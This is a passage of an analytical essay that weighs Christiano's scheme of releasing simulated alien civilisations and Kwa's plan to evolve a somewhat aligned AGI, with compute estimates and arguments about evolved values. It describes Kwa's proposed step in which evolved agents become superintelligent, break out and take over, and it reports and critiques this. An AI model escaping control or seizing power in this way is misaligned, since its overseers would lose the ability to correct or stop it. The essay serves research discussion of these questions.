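The operators can't simply wait and watch the simulated people run the scheme. The same commenter argued that if the operators simulate a civilisation perfectly, its people have less computing power than the operators do, and any civilisation they simulate has even less. Suppose that each level can devote a hundredth of its computing power to a simulation. The second level then has 1% of the operators' computing power and the third has 0.01%, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations. Bostrom had noted the same limit. One simulated computer can run another, for any number of levels, but the basement civilisation has to supply the computing power for all of them.

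A small civilisation could grow after its release by using the outside world's computers and factories. But the limit on its size makes the test harder, because the operators need to know what its people would do with a full-sized simulation of their own and lack the resources to let them run one. The commenter concluded that the operators would have to extrapolate, which requires an understanding of alien society.

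Christiano agreed that this takes some reasoning, but thought that anyone who could rerun evolution would have the resources for a great deal of testing. The operators could also recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes important decisions. Most importantly, simulating "a human who thinks they've seen expensive computation X" takes about as much computing power as simulating a human brain, and far less than computation X. The operators can therefore learn how a government would respond to a finished simulation by simulating the government and giving it a convincing report, without simulating the world that the report describes.

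That works well for a minister who reads a summary, but less well for the scientists who had spent 20 years building the simulation and could question it in detail. Christiano acknowledged that the results of the aliens' own experiments would be the hardest thing to simulate, and suggested testing the whole range of possible results. The commenter worried that these people's thinking would be mixed up with such computations long before the final decision, so there might be no clean point at which to insert a fake answer.

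### Following control along a chain

A released civilisation might face its own AI problem and hand over control in turn. The commenter proposed modelling this process as a Markov chain, in which each state is a civilisation with fixed probabilities of passing control to each of the others. Some states are "sinks", where the process stops because a civilisation has gone extinct, built aligned AI or found another way to prevent unaligned AI. A good policy makes the process as likely as possible to end in a good sink.

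In a simple version, a nice civilisation reaches a good outcome by itself half the time. Otherwise it hands over to a successor that is nice with probability *q*, and a mean successor counts as zero. Let *G* be the chance of a good outcome starting from a nice civilisation. Half of it comes from the first civilisation, and the rest comes from a nice successor that is in the same position as the first one was:

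*G* = 0.5 + 0.5*qG*, which gives *G* = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5*q*)

If the operators always pick a nice successor, *q* is 1 and *G* is 1, because control keeps moving until a civilisation succeeds. If they pick a nice successor two-thirds of the time, *G* is 0.75. The first civilisation contributes 0.5 of that, the second about 0.17, the third about 0.06, and later ones very little. If they pick a nice successor only a tenth of the time, *G* is about 0.53, hardly better than the 0.5 with no successor at all.

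*q* has to be about 0.89 to reach the 0.9 in Christiano's wager. If nice civilisations had a 10% chance of solving the problem themselves at each step, instead of 50%, *q* would have to be almost 0.99, because control would have to pass through many civilisations without a mistake.

The model also quantifies the danger of a civilisation that releases anybody. Suppose careful civilisations choose a nice successor two-thirds of the time, so that each has a 0.75 chance of a good outcome, but only a tenth of all civilisations are nice. A careless civilisation that succeeds alone half the time then has a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.54. That is much worse than a careful civilisation's 0.75, but far better than the 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075, from the random choice to which the commenter compared it, because a careless civilisation might never need a successor.

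Assigning mean successors a value of zero may overstate their value. Another commenter argued that, if morally valuable aliens could arise elsewhere in the part of the universe we could reach, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than destroying ourselves with nuclear weapons, because it would take their space too. If a mean successor is worth −0.2 and *q* is 0.1, the value of the nice civilisation's policy falls from 0.53 to 0.43. The civilisation would then do better with a policy of accepting extinction when its own efforts fail, which has a value of 0.5.

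The first commenter suggested that a civilisation that knows little about the others could choose its links by looking for a recognisable group. Enough of the group's members should have some chance of solving alignment, those who fail should mostly hand over control to other members, and outsiders should be able to tell who belongs without simulating a whole civilisation in detail. This resembles a "CliqueBot", a program that cooperates only with programs of its own kind. The commenter doubted that this was the best strategy, and it would exclude nice civilisations that look unfamiliar. But it avoids the recursive definition, because the members can agree on a visible mark.

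### Good in itself, or good for what it brings about elsewhere

Another commenter divided good successors into two kinds. A *directly good successor* does things we value with our part of the universe. An *indirectly good successor* may do nothing we value here, but handing it control "causes" a good outcome somewhere remote. The commenter put "causes" in quotation marks because no signal passes between the two places. Our choice is linked to that outcome because civilisations that reason like us make the same choice we do, and some of them are deciding whether to release people like us.

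A species that fills its galaxies with elaborate crystals and feels nothing we would recognise as joy could still be an indirectly good successor if it would release people like us. A species with friendships and music much like ours might be directly good even if it would never release anyone. Only the first species would pass Christiano's test for niceness. To find a directly good successor, the operators would instead have to study what a civilisation wants for itself.

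Christiano was "weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors", but thought the distinction was muddled. It depends partly on how much people are assumed to know about themselves behind the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which they choose without knowing who they will be. Someone who knows their values but not their position will treat a successor with alien values as a concession in a trade. If they don't know even their values, they may count the aliens' success as their own, which makes the two kinds of good successor hard to tell apart.

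The same commenter worried that someone who values aliens for their own sake and also uses UDT may count one intuition twice and end up too nice. Suppose a successor's future is worth 0.5 to us directly, and the policy of releasing such successors gains us another 0.5 elsewhere. The total is 1, which is above the 0.9 needed. But if 0.3 of the direct value came only from the feeling that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, the second 0.5 already includes it. The corrected total is 0.7, which is too low.

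Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any detailed view about values or decision theory, and before the distinction between the two. If he learned that decision theory explained the intuition, he would treat it as weaker evidence about his values, and vice versa. That correction is roughly right, although he added that he might endorse some forms of double counting. Another reader wondered whether people already do something similar when they care more about friends and family.

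### Later arguments about cooperation without contact

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between parties that never communicate, where each does its part because it predicts that the other will. Since Christiano's essay appeared, people have disagreed about whether such trade would make powerful agents kind. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* traces part of the dispute, beginning with *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was answering people who expected a paperclip maximiser to leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. He thought they had misunderstood theories like UDT, whose followers cooperate only when they gain from it and otherwise take whatever they can.

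This weakens Christiano's argument less than one might expect, because he used decision theory to guide our behaviour, not to constrain an AI's. He also proposed to test each civilisation, whereas Soares's opponents hoped for kindness from an AI that nobody had selected for kindness. But the point applies to civilisations that follow UDT, which will join the exchange only if they think others are likely to simulate civilisations like them. If a civilisation believes it is a rare accident, it will see little chance of getting a planet in return and will keep the one it has. Christiano later defended a different reason for hope that doesn't depend on a trade, which is that AI might be at least somewhat nice in the way that humans are somewhat nice to animals.

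Other writers have tried to estimate how much the trade is worth. In a discussion on *Eric Neyman's Shortform* about whether a world under misaligned AI "rounds to zero" in value, one participant guessed that perhaps half of its value would come from acausal trade and half from the AI itself. The same person thought that misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth spreading into space, because aliens might otherwise use the room. In a separate discussion, a commenter argued that most of what a civilisation achieves, good or bad, might come through its acausal influence on the rest of the multiverse, and that an unaligned AI's influence would probably be negative. Neither offered a calculation. If the second commenter is right, a successor that did good directly could still be a bad choice if it was a poor partner to everyone else. Operators would then have more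 reason to insist on niceness.

Nobody knows what share of civilisations would join an exchange, but operators who had simulated 100 of them would have a first estimate. *Philosophical Cyborg* suggests that the operators could also learn from patterns in how the simulated societies make decisions, for instance if many of them came to follow UDT. If 90 of the 100 turned out to be mean, most natural civilisations would probably be mean too, provided that the simulations resembled them. The operators would then also have to wonder whether their own civilisation was mean.

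## Estimates of the computing power required

Operators would need enough computing power to evolve a civilisation before they could choose a nice one. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), published six years before Christiano's essay, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun animal evolution. They were examining the argument from evolution to AI that Chalmers and others had made, one version of which has engineers copy evolution directly. They thank Christiano for comments, so he probably knew their figures when he called his own scheme intractable.

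### Counting neurons

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOPS is the number of operations it performs per second. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals, because the most expensive part of artificial evolution is usually testing the candidates. To test an animal's intelligence, the computer has to let its brain develop, learn and act. Their calculation has four steps:

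1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Birds, mammals, reptiles, tiny crustaceans and the rest raise the total to perhaps 10²⁵. Humans hardly matter here. Before farming, they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.
3. A very simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS to keep up with a living one.
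4. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life.

Multiplying these together gives 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOPS.

The published range is much wider, from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, mostly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOPS per neuron and gives a total of about 10⁴⁰. Dividing each neuron into many compartments can add another factor of 10,000, which gives the top of the range. A model that treats groups of neurons as units might need 1,000 times less computing power than the simple model, which gives 10³⁴, the lowest total that the stated factors produce. At 10³¹ FLOPS, each neuron would get one operation every 17 minutes, so the low end looks like a mistake unless it includes some further, unstated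 reduction.

Estimates are easier to compare by the total number of operations, which doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a computer running at 10³⁷ FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a lower figure by a similar method. She estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and the estimate based on evolution was the highest of her six biological estimates. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that our average ancestor over that time was about as simple as a nematode worm, that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at once, and that each one's nervous system did the equivalent of 10,000 FLOPS. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

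That is about 3,000 times less than Shulman and Bostrom's figure for simple neurons. The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 in how much thinking animals do at any moment, and by a factor of three in the length of time. The gap is modest for estimates this rough. Cotra's distribution allowed for 100,000-fold errors, and she wrote that she had not investigated her inputs very thoroughly.

Bostrom had earlier estimated the computation needed to simulate the brains of everyone who has ever lived, without the preceding evolution. He gave 10³² to 10³⁵ operations, but his calculation used a year of 3 million seconds, about a tenth of the real length. Multiplying his factors with the correct length gives roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. Human history would therefore be a tiny part of the total computation, and nearly all the rest would be used to simulate insects and worms.

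### Today's computers

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary Our World in Data published in December 2026. The figure comes from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, which has no estimate for about half of the notable models it tracks, including many of the newest, so larger runs may exist. On Cotra's numbers, the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra would cover about a minute and a half of evolution.

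All the world's AI chips together would provide much more computing power, but still far too little. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch's finding that the largest sites had the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. That implies a worldwide total equivalent to about 44 million H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so that many running continuously could do 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP in a year.

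| What the computer simulates | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training | Years on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human history only (Bostrom, corrected) | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ | 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ | 10,000 to 10 million |
| Evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁴ | 70 billion |
| Evolution, cheapest neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 200 billion |
| Evolution, simple neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 200 trillion |
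| Evolution, most detailed neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Even Cotra's figure would keep every AI chip on Earth busy for five times the present age of the universe.

The simulation may still be physically possible. Bostrom cited a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. It would complete Cotra's total in a tenth of a second and 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP in about five minutes. But a civilisation that could build such a machine would presumably have settled the question of advanced AI long before.

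### Bodies, landscapes and waiting for the next generation

These evolution totals pay only for nervous systems. The animals also need bodies, food, weather and one another.

If the operators used as much computing power for the world as for the brains, the total would only double, which is a negligible increase on this scale. On Cotra's figures, each square metre of the Earth's surface would then get about 20 billion FLOPS, so a plot ten metres by ten would get about as much as a cheap graphics card provides. That might be enough for rocks, trees and large animals. But if the world's share were divided among 10²¹ worms, each would get only 10,000 FLOPS to simulate its body and the soil around it. Cotra also noted that for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA properly might take more computing power than simulating their nervous systems.

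Shulman and Bostrom thought that accurately simulating physics at the microscopic level would take an infeasible amount of computing power, but they doubted that simulating evolution requires this. They also considered giving the simulated creatures robot bodies in the real world, where physics would not have to be simulated. Those bodies would move at ordinary speed, so important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

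The speed of a purely digital world is limited because each generation has to wait for the one before it. More chips let the operators simulate more animals at once, but don't make the animals grow up any faster. At a billion times normal speed, a signal could travel at most 0.3 millimetres in the time a neuron takes to fire. Today's chips take around a billion steps per second, so even a chip that updated a neuron at every step could run it only about a million times faster than life. At that speed, 600 million years of evolution would take 600 years. To finish in one year, the operators would also need evolution to take hundreds of times fewer generations.

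### What could make it cheaper

Natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that large brains use energy and delay maturity, so selection often works against them. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much of natural selection also acts on contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep arising. Engineers could select directly for intelligence, using a series of gradually harder tests. Cotra added that natural populations are as large as their surroundings can support, which is probably far larger than the search needs, and that breeding success in the wild depends heavily on luck.

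It is hard to say how much computing power all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, "for aught we know," it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Starting from 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, the world's AI chips would still take 2 billion years after a saving of five orders, and about 20,000 years after a saving of ten. With 25 orders, a single H100 could finish in nine hours. People have run evolutionary programs for much longer than that without getting a human-level mind, so 25 orders seems too many for any method tried so far.

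Simulating a simpler world would also reduce the computing power required. Shulman and Bostrom thought that the best environment for evolving intelligence was probably very different from our ancestors', and might test abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or good eyesight. Such an environment would suit someone who only wants an intelligent program, but it would weaken Christiano's moral argument, because creatures selected for solving logic puzzles, in a world without parasites or bad luck, would come from a very different distribution than we did. Small shortcuts didn't worry Christiano, but reducing the computing power by ten orders of magnitude would take drastic ones.

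Christiano's idea of simulating only individuals and small groups as they face important decisions would take very little computing power by comparison. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a human brain, simulating 1,000 people for a year takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. However, this reduces only the computing power needed for the test, and the operators would still have to evolve the aliens first.

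### Whether a second Earth would succeed

The figures so far assume that evolution produces a civilisation on the first attempt. If only one run in 1,000 succeeds, the expected computing power required is 1,000 times as high, and searching for a nice civilisation multiplies it again.

The fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth does not show that the odds of this were reasonable. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, explains why by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by echoes. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so finding it is evidence that it isn't. But intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*, and it arises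 because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The people on that planet would still see that intelligence had evolved there, as we do.

There are two main ways to reason about this. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in room 7. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people created. Everybody has a room number of ten or less if the coin landed heads, but only 1% do if it landed tails, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that more people exist. That favours tails by 100 to one, which exactly cancels the evidence from your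 room number, so you should be 50% sure of heads.

Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone is no evidence about how likely evolution was to produce observers like us. Under the self-indication assumption, it is overwhelmingly likely that such observers evolve easily, because there would then be far more of them. Critics find it suspicious to learn so much about biology from so little evidence. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain of it.

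Shulman and Bostrom found that even the self-indication assumption is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Someone who only wants to know whether AI is possible can ignore a factor of 1,000, but the operators might have to simulate 1,000 planets because of it.

### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees only that we will find one intelligent lineage, our own, so clever animals in other lineages are evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve.

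The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools. For their size, they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. The ancestor we share with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

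If evolution got from a worm to an octopus and separately to a crow, that stretch probably doesn't need extraordinary luck. But Shulman and Bostrom cautioned that an octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be scaled up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat everyone without being a step towards doing anything else. They also noted that all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and evolving neurons might be the step that took luck. Eyes similarly evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had.

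No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because humans are the dominant tool-users and have driven many species to extinction, possibly including potential rivals.

The operators also need the intelligent animals to develop a society that gets within a few decades of building advanced AI. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence independently, but neither has developed such a society, so the evidence from convergent evolution doesn't show that this later step is likely.

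### The dispute over hard steps

The timing of human evolution also suggests how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve is within a factor of about two of the time the Sun will keep the Earth habitable. He saw no reason why the two should be connected. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should probably have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it evolves on very few planets, and tends to appear late on those. Carter concluded that our evolution had depended on one or more *hard steps*, each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period.

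The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared this to picking locks by trial and error. Someone has an hour to open five locks, one after another, and we hear about it only if they succeed. One lock might normally take an hour and another 100 hours, but in the successful attempts both took perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, because otherwise the hour would have run out. So we can learn very little from the times about how hard the difficult locks are, but we can learn something about how many there are, because with many hard locks the last one should open just before the deadline.

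The Earth is about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. With *n* hard steps, the share of successful planets that complete them this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% for one step, 33% for five, 21% for seven and about 1% for 20. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and Shulman's slides give a range of zero to seven.

The difficulty of the steps matters more to the plan than their number. Suppose there are five, and each takes ten habitable periods on average. The chance that a planet completes all five in time is about (1/10)⁵ / 5!, or one in 12 million. Operators who had to restart every time a simulated sun grew too hot would need about 12 million planets. If they instead kept the sun from growing hotter and ran one world until each step happened, they would need about 50 habitable periods in total, which is still a lot of computing but far less. This works only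 if evolution can't get permanently stuck. Shulman and Bostrom mention that an early type of nervous system might fill every niche and prevent a better one from developing. And if one of the steps takes a billion habitable periods on average, even running a single world continuously would take too much computing. The timing of the steps on Earth would look much the same in both cases.

Some of the hard steps may have come too early to matter. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, listed the most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Operators who could design a simple animal with a working nervous system would skip the first four. Under Shulman and Bostrom's model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step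 has occurred since our line split from that of chimpanzees, although a single step would ruin the plan if it were hard enough.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They agree that the five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with gaps averaging 0.84 billion years. But they object to Carter's assumption that nothing delayed our arrival. They propose that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans, and that each evolved after geological change had made the planet habitable for it. For example, animals that breathe oxygen could not evolve until microbes had produced enough of it. Steps that seem to have happened only once need not have been improbable either, because several lineages might have taken the same step, with only one surviving.

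In that case, the operators could fill the simulated air with oxygen on the first day and skip the wait. However, they would have to get the planet's chemistry right, which would add to the computing power needed for the environment. Mills and colleagues present their proposal as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Until someone tests it, the chance that a rerun succeeds could be almost anywhere from near 0% to near 100%.

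### When the computers could exist

Shulman and Bostrom compared their estimate with the K computer, then the fastest in the world, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10³⁷ FLOPS would take about 140 years.

AI chips have improved the outlook considerably. Total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). New sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If capacity keeps growing at a rate between these two, the world's AI chips could first do Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP in a single year between 2047 and 2054, and 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP between about 2054 and 2062. These dates assume that every chip works on the simulation, that it succeeds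 the first time, and that the operators have solved the problem of waiting for each generation.

They also assume a supply of energy that the Earth doesn't have. An H100 draws about 700 watts. At that efficiency, doing 10⁴¹ FLOP in a year would take 13,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet. Doing it with a thousandth of that sunlight, which is still several times the energy humanity uses today, would require chips about 13 million times more efficient. The 2040s are therefore a very optimistic date.

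Current forecasts for advanced AI range from the next year or two to around the middle of the century. If the early forecasts are right, the simulation will be at least 20 years too late. The later ones overlap with the most optimistic dates for computers powerful enough to run it, but the plan still wouldn't work, because the same computers can train ordinary AI.

Cotra thought it about 90% likely that the amount of computation estimated for evolution, or less, would be enough to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Her median estimates for ordinary neural networks ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, which is a thousand to ten billion times less than for evolution. Developers may need even less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Somebody could therefore probably build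 advanced AI with a small fraction of the hardware needed to rerun evolution by brute force, long before anybody had enough hardware for the rerun. The plan could come first only if everyone agreed not to build advanced AI, perhaps for decades.

Alternatively, a project could try to evolve a civilisation with far less computing power. With 1% of today's AI chips for a year, it would have about 10²⁸ FLOP, so it would need to cut Cotra's estimate by 13 orders of magnitude. Nobody can rule that out, since Shulman and Bostrom's guesses at the possible reduction went as high as 25 orders of magnitude. But a way of evolving human-level minds with so little computing power would itself be a way of building advanced AI. A rival who copied the method could save more time by leaving out the civilisation and the test, so the disadvantage Kwa conceded would remain.

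## Whether evolved minds would want a future humans could value

Kwa's plan is meant to keep the advantages of evolved minds while skipping most of the evolution. He published *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 March 2022. He had thought about the plan for about 25 hours and gave it less than a 20% chance of being a good idea.

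### Kwa's plan

Kwa wrote for people who expect alignment to fail because nobody knows how to put human values into a machine. He pointed out that human evolution and culture have already produced minds with human values. If moderate changes to that history would still have produced something worth having, engineers could imitate the history without copying it exactly.

He measured success against humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what a group would want if it knew more, thought better and had reflected for longer. Kwa had heard people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guess that an AI aligned with elephants, or with aliens from an environment like ours, might be half as good as one that followed human CEV. They thought such an AI would be much better than one with a random goal.

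The plan goes like this:

1. Work out which features of human evolution and culture shaped our values. Kwa's examples are that genes determine the structure of the brain, that people can learn what others are thinking by questioning them, and that humans form couples and fall in love.
2. Design a training procedure that reproduces those features and leaves out as much as possible of the rest, perhaps as a series of simulated environments in which agents learn from rewards.
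3. Run it if alignment still looks intractable.
4. As the agents approach human ability, modify or breed them to bring their values closer to ours.
5. Let them become superintelligent, break out and take over before anyone builds a misaligned AI.

In step 4, Kwa would favour agents that are inclined to cooperate with aliens (which we would be to them), care about a wide range of beings and are cautious about AI. He thought that, with luck, this could apply as much selection as turned wolves into dogs, which he put at thousands of bits. One bit of selection halves the possibilities, so keeping the best of 1,000 candidates supplies about ten bits. By that simple count, thousands of bits would take hundreds of generations, but Kwa had in mind only the "last few". If breeders could apply that much selection, though, the earlier training would only have to produce the ingredients of kindness often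 enough for the breeders to find them, rather than produce kind agents reliably.

Kwa listed six conditions that must all hold. For example, the important features must be easier to find than a solution to alignment, and the work must not give somebody the means to build an unaligned AI. He thought research into human evolution was harmless, but that it would be irresponsible to invent more capable training methods just for this plan. Six independent conditions with a 75% chance each would all hold only 18% of the time, so his low confidence is not surprising. If the plan had a 20% chance of working and would then secure half the value of human CEV, it would be worth as much as a 10% chance of aligned AI, so only someone very pessimistic about alignment should prefer it.

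### Training competitiveness

*Training competitiveness* is how the resources needed to build a system compare with those needed to build a rival of equal ability. Kwa thought his plan would probably fail on this point. He thought developers might be able to agree to build it anyway if it was technically simple and took three times as much computing power as an unaligned AI, but "maybe not" if it took 1,000 times as much.

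If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, a developer who needs three times as much computing power as a rival would have to wait about a year to get it, and one who needs 1,000 times as much would have to wait about six to seven and a half years. Everyone else would have to hold back during that wait.

Kwa found several ways to reduce the computation needed. Simulated animals don't need bodies 50 times as heavy as their brains, or to live in groups of more than 500 to avoid inbreeding. More speculatively, engineers might replace natural selection with gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Both methods make small changes and keep what helps. Kwa suggested that they differ most in how they measure the size of a step. On his account, evolution's steps are more like changing one number in the network at a time, whereas gradient descent adjusts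 all of them together.

He was confident of saving several orders of magnitude, but the plan requires more. Cotra's compute estimate for evolution is about 10¹⁴ times the largest AI training run with a public estimate. Reducing that to 1,000 times would mean removing 11 orders of magnitude, and reducing it to three times would mean removing between 13 and 14.

Kwa hoped that the agents' values might settle early, so that ordinary training could take them from the level of an elephant to superintelligence. On Cotra's figures, this would save little computation by itself, because nearly all of it goes into simulating the much simpler animals that came earlier. To save much more, engineers would also have to skip the early stages of evolution. A reader of Kwa's post thought that skipping them would also help with values, since evolution restarted from chimpanzees might well produce creatures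 with values fairly similar to ours, while evolution restarted from the first RNA probably would not.

Every simplification also removes something that might matter. Another comment on the post describes how engineers could replace evolution with gradient descent, DNA with something easier to simulate, memories with downloads and the ancestral environment with a video game, until they are training a neural network to do things that seem nice "and hoping for the best". Kwa recognised this danger, writing that someone very pessimistic about coordination might expect competition to remove every feature that mattered.

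### Fragile values and a sturdy process

*Fragility of value* is the claim that a future missing even one part of human values could lose most of its worth, just as one wrong digit in a friend's phone number can connect you to a stranger. A standard example is a future that has everything we care about except novelty, in which people relive a single perfect experience for ever. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* imagines another, in which an AI fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets that perform strange dances, but nobody watches and neither the puppets nor the AI feels anything.

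The claim is easiest to defend if the parts of a good future multiply. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats value as a product of factors in arguing that the best futures are fragile. If a civilisation gets each of ten factors, such as freedom, friendship and consciousness, 90% right, its future is worth 90% of the best possible when the factors add up, but only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) when they multiply. With multiplication, a zero for consciousness alone makes the future worthless. To reach half the possible value, the civilisation would have to average about 93% across ten factors, or more than 99% across 100.

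Kwa accepted that a list of human values may be fragile in this way, but argued that the process that produced the list could still be robust. Even if deleting novelty from the list would remove most of the value, people whose ancestral savannah was slightly wetter may still have evolved to get bored without it. He put significant credence on the conjecture that fewer than 100 features of human evolution would be enough to secure half the value of human coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), though he said he was very confused about the moral questions behind it.

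One argument against him uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A billion digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can calculate them. If human values have high complexity, no short program can produce them, including "simulate evolution with these 100 features". Our values would then depend on a great many accidents that nobody could identify.

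However, the plan doesn't have to reproduce our values exactly. A short program with random events can produce many different sets of values, and Kwa needs only a good share of them to be acceptable. But an acceptable set still has to include everything essential. If a future without novelty is nearly worthless, for example, the aliens have to value novelty too. The process therefore has to produce the same essential values repeatedly, through histories that differ from ours and from one another.

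Forethought's *Is Eutopia the Default Outcome?* compares a near-best future to an island that a ship has to reach. The ship might reach it because the island is large. It might also reach a small island if the crew can navigate, meaning society works out what is good and then aims for it. Kwa's aliens could likewise start with odd values and still do well if reflection led them to the same conclusions as us. But if reflection only makes each species' starting values more consistent, it could move the aliens' values further from ours.

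It is also unclear how anyone would find the 100 features. One reader suggested starting with evolutionary psychology, which has many hypotheses about which ancestral conditions led to which behaviour, but only one species with human values has ever evolved. The researchers could check each feature by rerunning the training without it, which would take 100 more runs. Testing every pair, in case two features can replace each other, would take another 4,950.

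### Care and cruelty in other animals

If evolution reliably produces values like ours, similar values should keep appearing in social animals, and some of them do. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for hungry companions, including unrelated ones. Elephants stay with injured members of the herd and try to lift them. Worker bees die defending the hive.

Biologists explain such behaviour with a handful of mechanisms. Animals help relatives because relatives share their genes, and they help neighbours who return the favour. They may also help when others are watching, because a good reputation brings help later. Cooperation can survive in close-knit clusters where helpers mostly meet other helpers, and groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't. None of this depends on being human, and a species could hardly build a civilisation without some of it. So a simulated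 civilisation would probably have something like loyalty, and perhaps something like fairness. (Researchers have also tested how readily cooperation arises in simulated populations.)

The same mechanisms also favour cruelty. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which brings the mothers back into breeding condition sooner. Some ants raid other colonies and raise the stolen young as workers. Chimpanzees comfort each other after fights, but they also patrol the edges of their territory and kill neighbours they catch alone. If groups compete, evolution can favour kindness inside the group and violence towards outsiders.

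Bonobos complicate the idea that evolution reliably produces the same values. They and chimpanzees are equally closely related to us, and their lines separated only one or two million years ago. Yet neighbouring groups of bonobos, unlike those of chimpanzees, often meet peacefully, feed together and groom each other. After hundreds of millions of years of shared ancestry, a small difference in recent history was enough to change how two very similar apes treat strangers. Both species care for their young and form friendships, so some values do seem to evolve reliably. Concern for outsiders seems less reliable, and humans would be outsiders to any simulated civilisation.

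Soares suggests that humans care about outsiders because our ancestors depended on people beyond their families, weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour would gain them, and became powerful before natural selection could remove the excess kindness. A species that calculated better, or evolved more slowly, might have come to care about far fewer others. He guessed that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, as we would be after a hand-over, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly.

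A related criticism is that human kindness is stable partly because people have always lived among others with roughly equal power. A released civilisation would think far faster than its hosts and control their planet, so its people would face conditions that their habits of fairness had not evolved for.

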